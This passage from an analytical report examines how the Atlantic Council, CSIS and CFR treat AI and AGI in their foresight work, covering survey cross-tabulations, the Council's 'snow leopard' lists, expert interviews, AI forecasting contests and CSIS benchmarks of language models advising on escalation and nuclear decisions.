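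### The missing comparison between AGI and everything else

A survey about AI alone, such as the one Brandt and Segal describe in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, can cover the technology in more detail. The Atlantic Council's survey covers much more than AI, so the Council can group respondents by their answer to one question and compare their answers to others, a method called cross-tabulation.

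Aylward and colleagues do this several times in the 2026 edition:

| Respondents compared | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those who expect a "democratic depression" and those who expect a democratic renaissance | The United Nations will lose influence | 77% and 60% |
| The same groups | The World Trade Organization will lose influence | 71% and 48% |
| Those who expect the United States to lead militarily and those who expect another power to | The United States will keep its alliances in Europe, Asia and the Middle East | 70% and 49% |
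| The same groups | The United States will keep its central role in NATO | 67% and 39% |
| Those who expect China to lead economically and the others | The dollar will lose some of its dominance | More likely in the first group |

Aylward and colleagues also find that 83 percent of respondents who expect a democratic depression think the world will be worse off in ten years, while 66 percent of those who expect a renaissance think it will be better off. They publish no such comparison between respondents who do and don't expect AGI, although a majority expects it and it would presumably affect the economy, the military balance and much else. They also don't compare respondents who are hopeful about AI with those who are fearful.

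The published totals don't show whether respondents who expect AGI are more or less pessimistic than those who don't. Fifty-eight percent of respondents expect AGI, and 63 percent expect a worse world. If everyone answered both questions, anywhere from 36 to 100 percent of those who expect AGI could also expect a worse world. If the share were 36 percent, all the other respondents would have to be pessimists, and if it were 100 percent, only 12 percent of the others would be. The totals are also consistent with the two groups being equally pessimistic.

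Fifty-eight percent of respondents expect China to be the leading economic power in 2036, and the same share expect AGI. It is also unclear how many people hold both views. They could make up as few as 28 percent of those who expect AGI, or all of them. The overlap would be useful to know because the Council's own economists count American investment in AI among their reasons for doubting that China will overtake the United States.

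Only 14 percent of respondents named disruption from technology such as AI as the biggest threat to prosperity. Even if all of them expect AGI, at least three-quarters of the people who expect machines that can do any mental task as well as a person named a different threat. They may expect the economic gains from AGI to outweigh the job losses, or they may think a major war would be worse. They may also have answered the question about AGI and then gone back to thinking about the world as they had before.

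56 percent of respondents expect AI to have a positive effect on global affairs, but 63 percent expect a worse world, so at least 19 percent expect both. This group expects other causes to do more harm than AI does good.

The latest survey had enough respondents for the Council to compare the roughly 260 people who expected AGI with the roughly 190 who did not. A difference of ten percentage points between the two groups would usually exceed two standard errors. Aylward and colleagues published comparisons based on weaker evidence. For example, they report that 48 percent of respondents from the Global South expect a world war, against 40 percent of the others, although the first group had only about 80 people and the difference is just 1.3 standard errors.

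In the Atlantic Council's first survey, 53 percent of all respondents expected social media to harm democracies, compared with 69 percent of those who expected the number of democracies to shrink. The Council took this as a sign that the two expectations were connected. It also asked about AGI, war, prosperity and American power in the same survey, so it could have looked for similar connections between AGI and the other three.

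A cross-tabulation would be the closest a survey can come to the removal test for scenarios. If people who expect AGI foresee much the same world as people who don't, AGI makes little difference to their picture of the future. A large difference would be harder to interpret. Older respondents were more hopeful about AI in 2023, and if they are also more likely to expect AGI, age could link the two beliefs even if neither causes the other. The Council could check this by comparing people of similar ages, but the groups would be smaller and the results less certain.

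## AI in the Atlantic Council's horizon scanning and expert interviews

Horizon scanning looks for developments that a survey's editors might not think to ask about, especially small or slow ones that could matter a great deal later. The Atlantic Council does this by identifying six such developments a year, which it calls "snow leopards." Of the thirty so far, two depend on AI and one other uses it. Events later in 2026 tested two claims about AI from that year's expert interviews.

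### How the Council chooses snow leopards

Engelke's *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in 2022* defined a snow leopard as a phenomenon that is known but underappreciated. Unlike a black swan, it is something people can find plenty of evidence for in advance if they look hard enough. It can also be much older than a "weak signal", the usual term for an early sign of a new trend. Engelke's best example is the shipping container, which dates from 1956. It took more than a decade to prove its worth and even longer to spread through the world's ports and railways, but it drove the globalization of the late twentieth century. Engelke concluded that a technology usually disrupts the world when it spreads, long after its invention.

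Engelke picked the first six "snow leopards" himself. Younger employees have chosen them since, because the Council thinks they notice things their older colleagues overlook. At first these employees came from the Scowcroft Center, and for the Atlantic Council's *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in 2024* they "compared notes" and settled on six. For *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in 2025*, the Council also drew on staff from its other departments, and the group searched scientific journals and the websites of obscure government departments.

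None of the introductions to the lists mentions a scoring system or any rejected candidates, so the selection of entries seems to have been informal. A few people's interests can therefore shape the results. Imran Bayoumi of the Scowcroft Center wrote or co-wrote seven of the eighteen entries in the 2023 to 2025 editions, on subjects from car batteries to Antarctica.

| Edition | Snow leopards | Those that depend on AI |
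|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cities as climate leaders; genetically engineered mosquitoes; technology start-ups in poorer countries; laboratory-grown meat; a new mass environmental movement; conflict caused by hunger | None |
| 2023 | Regulation of algorithms; companies leaving China early; batteries built into car frames; protests by platform workers; geoengineering; reconciliation between Japan and South Korea | Regulation of algorithms |
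| 2024 | Competition over Antarctica; climate damage to shipping routes; super-reflective white paint; the spread of long-range precision weapons; Palau's importance in a US-China conflict; cheaper desalination | None |
| 2025 | Terrorist attacks on undersea cables; geothermal energy; a powder that captures carbon dioxide; the return of wild land; quantum batteries; young people's belief in misinformation | None |
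| 2026 | Technology companies that intervene in wars; migrants who return with new skills; kelp forests; the decline of human rights treaties; cultural erasure driven by AI; neurotechnology that reads minds | Cultural erasure; neurotechnology in part |

The first entry in the Atlantic Council's *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in 2023* is about how governments are responding to an older kind of AI. Recommendation algorithms decide what billions of people see online and can spread extremist conspiracy theories. Other algorithms help banks decide on loans and employers on promotions. The government responses include a Chinese law that lets users refuse algorithmic recommendations and New York City's limits on AI in hiring. The Council warned that regulators would struggle to prove that an algorithm had caused anyone's opinion or behavior. The entry went online within weeks of ChatGPT's release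 but does not mention chatbots.

The neurotechnology entry covers brain implants and other devices, including a decoder that researchers have built to turn brain activity, measured in an MRI scanner, into text that roughly matches a person's thoughts. The decoder uses a version of the language models behind chatbots and would not work without them. Early versions needed most of a day in the scanner to learn one person's patterns, but a version tested in 2025 needed an hour. The Council expects benefits, for example for patients who cannot speak after a stroke, but also dangers to privacy.

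Elsewhere in the lists, AI is only incidental. The 2025 entry on misinformation notes that algorithms favor posts that attract attention, but it is mainly about young people's difficulty telling real headlines from false ones. The lists show no surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release. The two editions that followed 2023 and 2024, its first two full years, have no entry on AI.

### "The cultural erasure driven by AI"

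Only one snow leopard has generative AI as its main subject. Dominique Ramsawak wrote it for the Atlantic Council's *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in the decade ahead*. She works in communications at the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and studied AI policy.

Ramsawak notes that generative AI is now part of search engines, social media and virtual assistants, so the data behind it affects how people understand the world. Most of that data comes from North America and Western Europe and is largely in English. It seldom includes knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth or keep in local archives. AI's answers may therefore omit a culture or reduce it to a stereotype. Ramsawak's example is AI-generated "Caribbean culture", which tends to consist of beaches, rum and steelpan music and to leave out the region's many languages and ethnic histories.

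Ramsawak concedes in the web version that search engines never gave a full picture of small cultures either, but she sees two differences. AI processes far more material far faster, and its output looks finished. Someone who searched for pictures of Trinidad used to get a page of them to compare, whereas an image generator offers a single composite. The second difference is more persuasive, because search engines were fast too.

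Ramsawak's most serious claim is that if AI becomes the usual way to encounter culture, small nations, Indigenous groups and speakers of minority languages could lose control of their own stories, and the version that survives may be the one that foreign markets prefer. For that to happen, members of these cultures would also have to start seeing themselves through AI, because ignorance among foreigners does not erase a culture that its own members still practice. She mentions this step only in passing. She thinks it might happen, but she offers no evidence of it and no measurements of how poorly AI represents small cultures.

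Ramsawak wants island states to use their position at the United Nations to press for international standards, and she wants the datasets to include more diverse heritage. She does not discuss how the second proposal could conflict with her wish for communities to keep control of their heritage. A community that gives its oral history to a foreign AI company may be portrayed more accurately, but it also gives up some of that control.

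AI clearly passes the removal test here, since the entry would have no subject without it. But the harm comes from how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is, and a more capable model might well describe the Caribbean more faithfully.

### Whether frontier AI is too prominent to be a snow leopard

A snow leopard has to be little-noticed, and frontier AI has been front-page news since early 2023, so even an employee who believed that AI would decide the course of the century would have had a good reason to leave it off the list. This may explain why only two or three of the thirty entries are about AI, which seems low given that Aylward and colleagues found that 58 percent of the Council's own survey respondents expect AI to reach human level within ten years.

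Climate change makes this defense less convincing. It was famous long before ChatGPT, yet at least eleven of the thirty snow leopards are about climate, energy or conservation. The staff looked for little-noticed topics within climate change, such as white paint and kelp, rather than listing climate change itself. The Atlantic Council described this approach in 2024, when it pointed out that a high-profile threat can draw attention away from related threats, as nuclear weapons do from missiles. AI must have neglected related topics as well, and Ramsawak found one of them. The 2025 list came close to identifying another, the electricity used by data centers. Its entry on geothermal energy cites a forecast that American demand for electricity will grow much faster than before, but it does not mention data centers, although the scenarios in the same edition do.

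The defense also fails for the first list. In December 2021, developers had been using GPT-3 for a year and a half, but few people outside the industry had heard of large language models. The press mostly ignored the technology, which was about to spread after years of development. Engelke describes the shipping container in almost the same way, but he chose mosquitoes and laboratory-grown meat as his new technologies. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the year he was writing about. The omission is forgivable, since any list of six will leave out nearly everything.

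Nobody proposed AI in general as a snow leopard after 2022, probably because it was too prominent. The lists also included few narrower AI subjects, more likely because of who wrote them and what those people worked on.

### The five experts in "AI and the future"

The Atlantic Council released the interviews in February 2026. All five experts belong to the Council's Technology Programs, and their backgrounds are mostly in policy and security. The written chapter groups 21 short excerpts under five questions. A third of the excerpts answer the first question, how good AI is at predicting the future.

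Graham Brookie, who heads the programs, is the most confident about what AI will be able to do. He thinks AGI is "highly likely" to arrive, apparently within ten years, and adds that this would not necessarily mean rule by killer robots.

Emerson Brooking, of the same lab as Ramsawak, expects progress to hit "something that feels like a ceiling" soon. He thinks AI has improved exponentially only because companies have supplied exponentially more computing power and energy, which they can't do forever. He suggests watching the context window, the amount of information a model can take in at once. According to Brooking, it held about 4,000 characters when ChatGPT appeared, 100,000 a year later and up to 2 million in some models by the time of the interview. He says exponential growth from here might put AI on a path to AGI. But his figures already show a 25-fold increase in the first year and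 a 20-fold increase over roughly the next two, which is slower but still exponential, so it is unclear what new development would be a sign of that path.

Trey Herr, who runs the Council's work on cybersecurity policy, predicts that the AI market is a bubble that will burst. Some companies will fail, and ordinary people may lose money. The collapse would also free up computing equipment and skilled workers, which Herr thinks could stimulate innovation.

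Trisha Ray, who studies the geopolitics of new technologies, says that AI as people use it now is "not transformational yet". She compares it with the industrial revolution, which moved economic growth from farms to cities and changed politics. In her view, AI has done nothing similar so far and is a continuation of the digital revolution.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles doubted in a comment on the survey that more data and computing power would produce real thinking. She also sees public distrust as a major risk to AI's progress, citing polls in which 60 percent of American adults did not trust AI to be fair. A series of accidents on top of this distrust could scare away customers and then investors. She sees promise in "world models", which predict the next action rather than the next word, as language models do, and could make robots much more useful.

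These views conflict less than they seem to. Herr's bubble is about share prices and company failures, and AGI could arrive before or after a crash. Ray describes the present, so she could agree with everything Brookie expects of 2036. Brookie and Brooking are the hardest to reconcile, but both could be right if the ceiling is above human level. The Atlantic Council published separate excerpts and did not have the experts respond to one another, so readers cannot tell which of them would accept these interpretations.

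Herr and Brooking disagree more clearly about who will benefit from AI. Herr compares AI to the personal computer, which freed people from having to ask an institution for computer time, and says AI has put complex research into everyone's hands. Brooking fears that the most capable systems may need so much energy and money that only a few people will have access to them.

The experts say little about how AI would affect the other subjects the Council covers. Brookie mentions warfare in half a sentence. Ray expects more governments to pursue "sovereign AI", meaning models that follow national laws, protect national security, help the home economy and reflect the country's values. But she says no country can build every part of such a system alone. In the excerpts, none of the experts mentions China or Taiwan, which dominate the survey in the same edition.

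### The chatbot test

The experts also gave AI chatbots some of the questions from the Council's survey about 2036. The Council presents the results in the videos. In the written chapter, it does not name the chatbots, list the questions, report the answers or explain how the experts judged them, so readers can't repeat the test or compare the chatbots with the 447 human respondents from the chapter alone.

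The answers would have been difficult to judge in any case, because nobody will know until 2036 whether China has attacked Taiwan by then. Until then, a chatbot's answer can only be compared with human opinion, and agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy, because language models learn from human writing and may repeat a common view. The Council could run a more useful test by recording each model's version and the exact wording of the questions, asking for probabilities, repeating each question several times, and keeping the answers to score later. This would cost little, and by 2036 the Council would know whether its network or the chatbots had forecast better.

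### "New information" and the unit distance conjecture

Brookie told the Atlantic Council that AI "cannot produce new information" or expand the knowledge companies train it on. He thought it could find insights and trends in existing material that would take people a long time to see.

Three months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a square with sides of one unit, for example, give four such pairs, since the diagonals are too long. Erdős believed that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof that he was wrong.

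Brookie might answer that a proof only draws out what was already implicit in the rules of mathematics, so it counts as insight rather than information. On that reading, he meant that a model can't observe the world and report a fact that nobody has recorded. That distinction is defensible, but it makes the limitation much less important, since a human mathematician at a desk has it too. As a statement about knowledge, the claim was wrong, because for eighty years nobody knew the conjecture was false, until a model disproved it.

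The result also bears on forecasting. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew that argument because models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. He also reported that they were still improving dramatically with more computation, which does not support Brooking's expectation that they would soon hit a ceiling. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the matter, but he had published the opposite view only a year before.

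### AI in forecasting contests

DeBlanc-Knowles said she would not trust today's AI systems to forecast global affairs. She thinks AI predicts well where patterns are stable and records are long, as with traffic, near-term weather or aircraft maintenance, but world politics depends on human decisions. She compared the problem to the Super Bowl, where a model with enough data might predict the likely contenders but could not predict the tackle that injures a star player.

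AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a similar result from a different test. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

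The forecasting website Metaculus also runs a regular comparison between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each season:

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
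| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Most bots were much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

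When the Council published its interviews, the professionals had clearly won the latest completed season in the table, so deBlanc-Knowles had good evidence for distrusting AI. The spring season, in which their lead almost vanished, was already under way. Her distrust has held up better than her reason for it. Human decisions and freak injuries are hard for people to predict too, so if they explained AI's weakness, AI should not have been able to draw level with the professionals. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation in Jutarnji list of an article from The Economist, raises the harder question of whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass.

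Brooking made the narrower claim that opening a language model and asking what will happen next would serve a policymaker poorly. The contests do not directly refute this, because the winners are not ordinary chatbots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Herr had predicted something similar, a "geopolitical chatbot" connected to a relevant database, but he expected small, specialized models and thought they were "a ways off". *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialized systems.

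### From four-month contests to ten-year questions

Metaculus' *FutureEval* covers geopolitics along with science, health and technology, so its subjects overlap with those of the Council's survey, but its time span is much shorter. The main bot tournament restarts every four months, and a typical question from the spring was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year. Recent figures are a much better guide to Tesla's quarterly deliveries than to the world of 2036.

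Small errors also grow over time. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan at 2 percent in any four months, and another puts it at 3 percent. Over one four-month season, their forecasts are so close that a contest could hardly show which is better. If the chance stays constant over ten years, or thirty such periods, the first forecast implies a 45 percent chance of an attack within the decade (1 − 0.98³⁰), and the second implies a 60 percent chance (1 − 0.97³⁰). The two forecasters would therefore give opposite answers to the Council's question.

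Short contests also let developers learn from their mistakes several times a year. Nobody gets that kind of practice at ten-year forecasts, including the Council's respondents, whose first survey was about 2033. The contests therefore do not show that AI is good at ten-year forecasts, but there is no comparable evidence that the Council's experts are.

Some of the survey's questions could not be used in a contest as written. Judges could easily recognize an attack on Taiwan, but even careful judges could disagree about whether AI had been good for global affairs. Foresight also relies heavily on conditional questions, such as what would happen to trade if there were a war. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among AI's remaining challenges, because success on ordinary questions may not carry over to them.

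The bots in these contests answer questions that people have written, but finding a snow leopard means noticing that something deserves a question. DeBlanc-Knowles told the Atlantic Council that an AI system could not creatively think of a new event, and the contest results can't show whether she is right. The Council could ask several models for six snow leopards each, mix them with the staff's choices, and let readers pick the best without knowing where they came from.

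## AI research at the two institutions outside the general outlooks

CSIS and the Atlantic Council both employ specialists who work mainly on AI and whose publications cover frontier models far more than the general outlooks do. These specialists have tested how the models would advise a government in a crisis, argued that AI should change American grand strategy, and drafted a national AI policy with executives from AI companies. But they write little about AGI, and few of their conclusions appear in the two institutions' scenarios.

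### AI as a tool of foresight and as its subject

A foresight unit can use AI every day and still describe a future in which AI changes nothing. The word "AI" in a unit's description may therefore refer only to its methods rather than to what it studies.

The Futures Lab at CSIS applies language models and older kinds of machine learning to long-running trends to see which are continuing and which are changing. It also adapts language models to questions about international security on Donovan, a platform from its partner Scale AI, and uses them in wargames about national strategy and to support decisions. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* describes how AI could also help in peace talks by tracking proposals from draft to draft and generating scenarios that give negotiators more options.

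The lab's researchers also study how AI changes the work of military staffs and how it might affect the options, risks and time that leaders think they have.

The lab's best-known AI project belongs partly to each category. It examines the tool by testing language models as advisers, but the results matter for the future only if governments come to rely on such advice.

### A test of models as foreign-policy advisers

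*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the lab built with Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the model being tested must advise it either to accept the border or to rush troops into the disputed area.

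The experts wrote 400 scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B". The team then replaced these placeholders with real countries, which produced 66,473 questions. Some scenarios suited many more pairs of countries than others, so the team averaged the answers within each scenario before averaging across scenarios.

The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They differed most on escalation, the only domain where the differences were statistically significant. When the only options were to use force or not, Claude chose force about 17 percent of the time and the smaller Llama about 45 percent, according to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Qwen2 was close to the smaller Llama, while GPT-4o was the least likely to escalate. Adding a third option, such as a threat, changed the pattern. Gemini, which often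 chose force when it had two options, mostly chose the threat when it had three.

The advice also depended on the country. Given two options, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The results were largely the same when the team repeated the analysis using only scenarios that all five countries shared.

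In April 2025 the lab added a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* warned that DeepSeek's tendency to escalate was particularly acute when it advised free Western countries. However, every model in the test gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. In the comparison by country, DeepSeek was indistinguishable from two American models, Gemini and the larger Llama.

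Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has no correct answers. A model that never recommends force would be a bad adviser to a country under invasion. The team suggested giving human experts the same scenarios, which would at least show whether 45 percent is high. They also tested the models only in English and mostly on rich and powerful states.

The models are also hard to compare because the team sampled them differently. It recorded only the most probable answer for the open models but averaged five runs for the closed ones. If a model leans toward force by 55 to 45 on some question, the first method records force every time, while the second records it in roughly 55 percent of runs. Claude and GPT-4o were closed, while Qwen2 and Llama were open, so part of the gap between them could come from the sampling method. The method can't explain the whole gap, because the larger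 Llama and Mixtral were also open and escalated about as often as Claude.

The results also age quickly. The team tested the closed models in December 2024, but the conference version of *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) did not appear until May 2026. The smaller Llama was never a frontier model.

### Nuclear decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a second benchmark, with newer models and a better design. It has 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 questions, then put each question to eight models five times. They shuffled the answer options every time because models tend to favor certain positions in a list.

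In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons from 8 percent of the time (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. But when a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same recommendation every time on only 43 percent of the questions. This inconsistency is arguably more worrying than a steady bias, which an official could learn to correct for.

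The lab had already used an earlier version of this study to influence policy. Shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, Jensen and Yasir Atalan, the lab's deputy director, argued in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* that Chinese models had worrying tendencies. They wanted both governments to test any AI used in military crises and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Several of their figures differ from those in the August paper:

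| | Commentary before the May summit | Paper of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Seven | Eight |
| Recommended nuclear use most often | DeepSeek, more than 10% | Gemini, 1.9% |
| Threatened nuclear use most often | DeepSeek and Qwen, around 20% | GLM, 22%, and DeepSeek, 20% |
| Advice to acquire nuclear weapons | DeepSeek and Qwen gave it significantly more often than some others | No significant difference between any two models |

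The team may have changed the models or the scenarios between the two versions. Either way, the August paper gives much less support to the claim that Chinese models are especially dangerous, although the two models that made the most nuclear threats are both Chinese. The case for testing doesn't depend on that claim, because all eight models gave unstable answers.

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* urges governments to expand benchmarking through partnerships with companies. The advice may be sound, but Scale AI, which helps to fund the lab behind the paper, has a commercial interest in it. The company calls itself "the leading evaluation partner" for advanced language models.

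Both benchmarks suggest a plausible scenario axis, although neither is a forecast of 2035. A crisis between two governments could end differently depending on whether both rely on models that tend to recommend threats or on models that tend to recommend restraint. None of the general scenarios from either institution includes AI advisers.

### AI as a reason for American restraint

CSIS's main unit for AI policy is the Wadhwani AI Center, active since 2023. According to CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center*, it works on AI governance, competition between countries, and defense, and regularly advises US officials. Topics of its publications and podcasts from September 2025 to April 2026 included Nvidia's chips in China, American state laws on AI, and Russian drones. None of the titles on its page refers to AGI, but titles may not show everything a publication covers. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence*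 page also lists a podcast episode with two writers of the second International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Still, the center seems to work mostly on decisions that governments face now.

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 essay from CSIS's Futures Lab, Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen argue that AI strengthens the case for "restraint", a strategy in which the United States avoids military commitments it doesn't need for its own security. The essay doesn't use scenarios or a model.

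Lonergan and Jensen give two main reasons. The first is that nuclear deterrence already protects the United States, so a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten American territory. The second is that AI's greatest effects will be economic, so the country would gain more from data centers, cheap energy and secure supplies of chips and minerals than from wars abroad. They add that drones and software could replace some soldiers, which would allow a smaller defense budget.

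Lonergan and Jensen also think AI changes who takes part in grand strategy. Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025 and Google $85 billion, more than most countries spend on national security. They expect looser alliances of governments, companies and state investment funds to form around such investments.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that deterrence will hold. If better AI let a rival locate American submarines or disable the systems that command them, a gap in AI would threaten the homeland directly, and restraint could be dangerous. Lonergan and Jensen do not discuss this possibility, although Jensen's lab studies AI and nuclear decisions.

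The essay treats AI as a powerful driver but explores only one course for its development. Lonergan and Jensen briefly mention three thinkers who differ on what will be decisive. Stuart Russell stresses whether AI systems remain aligned with human preferences, Nick Bostrom whether the world develops institutions to govern them, and Yann LeCun whether open research replaces today's dominant models. Each view could be the basis of a separate scenario with its own best strategy, but the essay doesn't develop them.

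Even so, the essay could have improved one of CSIS's general scenarios. In *U.S. Global Leadership Falters*, Alterman expected a United States in retreat to pay less attention to the Middle East. Lonergan and Jensen point out that state funds in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are investing heavily in American AI companies. This gives Washington a new reason to stay involved in the Gulf, though with fewer soldiers.

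### The Atlantic Council's AI Commission

The Atlantic Council's largest recent work on AI came from its GeoTech Center, which studies technology policy. *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) is the final report of a commission that met for eight months and included executives from Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Meta, NVIDIA and Anthropic. The Council's staff and contributors wrote the chapters, and the recommendations came from the commission's discussions.

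Brookie and Coley Felt write in the introduction that the question is "no longer whether AI will reshape the international order" but who will lead the order that results. The commission's main argument is that leadership depends on six things at once: innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and allies. Weakness in one limits progress in another. New chips, for example, are of little use without the electricity to run them. The commission therefore proposes a national scorecard to track all six.

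The commission worries most that public distrust will slow AI adoption and leave the United States behind. It cites surveys in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79 to 84 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand.

The commission says very little about AGI. It mentions the race toward AGI or superintelligence mainly to say that the spread of existing AI through the economy deserves equal attention. It also argues that AI's effects on society will keep growing even if model progress levels off, so it thinks much the same strategy would be right whether or not the models keep improving rapidly. That is a reasonable aim for advice that has to outlast several governments. AI is the subject of the whole report but not quite a discrete driver in it, because the futures differ mainly in what the United States does.

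Cybersecurity is the exception. The commission warns that an adversary being first to acquire game-changing cyber capabilities through AI could be catastrophic for American security and economic stability. Here a different course for frontier AI would lead to a different world, but the commission uses the possibility to argue for urgency without describing what would follow.

The companies represented on the commission may have influenced these priorities. Frederick Kempe, the president of the Atlantic Council and a member of the commission, said they were worth nearly $18 trillion together. They would benefit from several of the recommendations, such as help with exports and faster permits for energy projects. The Council says it controls its conclusions, whoever funds the work. The commission also went beyond the industry's wishes by recommending safety standards and incident reporting.

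### People who work on both

Several of the specialists have contributed to the general outlooks:

| Person | Specialist work | Contribution to a general outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Allen | Wadhwani AI Center | Comments on *Trust Fails* |
| Graham Brookie | Executive director of the AI Commission, and an editor and author of its report | Interview for *Global Foresight 2036* |
| Tess deBlanc-Knowles | Editor and author of the commission's report | Interview, and a comment on the survey |
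| Trisha Ray | Author of the commission's chapter on talent | Interview |
| Trey Herr and Emerson Brooking | Cybersecurity policy and digital forensics at the Atlantic Council | Interviews |

The institutions therefore do involve their AI specialists in foresight, but usually either late, as CSIS did with Allen, or separately, as the Atlantic Council did with its interviews. None of these six people is listed as a scenario author.

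Influence in the other direction is also hard to find. In the chapter on its overall findings, the Atlantic Council commission calls for "strategy and foresight beyond the current innovation cycle". It does not mention that the Council publishes an annual foresight report with a survey that has covered AGI since 2022.

Contributors to the same report can start from different assumptions about AI. In the note that opens the commission's report, Brookie and the two co-chairs call AI part of "the greatest technological change in human existence". In the interview the Council released four months earlier, Ray, who wrote one of the report's chapters, called AI in its present use not yet transformational. Large claims are normal in an opening note, but a reader of both publications would struggle to tell what the Council's technology staff believe.

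### Division of labor or separate assumptions

A sensible division of labor could explain why the general outlooks contain so little of this research. They have to cover war, trade and climate in a few dozen pages, and a reader who wants to know about chip exports can turn to the specialists. Programs also differ in their funders and readers.

But a division of labor should affect only how much each publication says about AI, and the assumptions of the general scenarios and the specialist work also conflict. The commission takes it as settled that AI will reshape the international order, while "China ascendant" describes a complete change in that order without mentioning AI. The commission's report cites data that could help explain such a change. On one platform, Chinese open models grew from 1.2 to 30 percent of use during 2025.

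Timing explains part of the conflict. Both institutions published their latest scenarios in the first half of 2025, before Lonergan and Jensen's essay and the commission's report, and opinions about AI changed quickly in between. The Futures Lab's first benchmark is a fairer comparison because CSIS presented it in February 2025, three months before Alterman's scenarios. The scenarios do not take it into account, although Alterman may have drafted most of them by February.

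On balance, division of labor explains why the general outlooks lack detail about AI, but not why AI is absent from their stories about which country becomes stronger. The more likely reason for that is that each program worked from its own assumptions and nobody was responsible for reconciling them. Closer cooperation would probably have added chips, data centers and AI advisers to the scenarios, but not necessarily AGI, which the specialists rarely discuss.

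If the Atlantic Council keeps to its usual schedule, its next Global Foresight will appear in early 2027, the first edition since the commission's report. If it includes another scenario in which China overtakes the United States but AI is not mentioned, timing will no longer explain the omission.

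## Outlooks that make AI the main uncertainty, and the case for each approach

Neither CSIS nor the Atlantic Council has used AI as a scenario axis in a general outlook, but two other institutions built sets of futures around it in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank and membership organization, surveyed foreign-policy experts about frontier AI and the world order of 2035. The British government's science office wrote five scenarios about AI in 2030.

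### CFR's four worlds

CFR collected 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, from its own members and from partner institutes abroad. In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents moved two sliders. One ran from a world where two or three actors can build frontier AI to a world where dozens can. The other ran from common rules that all major countries follow, with enforcement, to a separate and competing set of rules in each. Together they give four worlds:

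| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated capability | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| Diffused capability | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 46 percent of respondents expected concentration of capability and 54 percent expected diffusion. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60, so most leaned clearly one way, although they expressed little confidence in their estimates. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether larger models will keep getting better, or may understand "diffusion" differently. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and older. The oldest group was the largest, so a younger panel would probably have leaned toward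 concentration.

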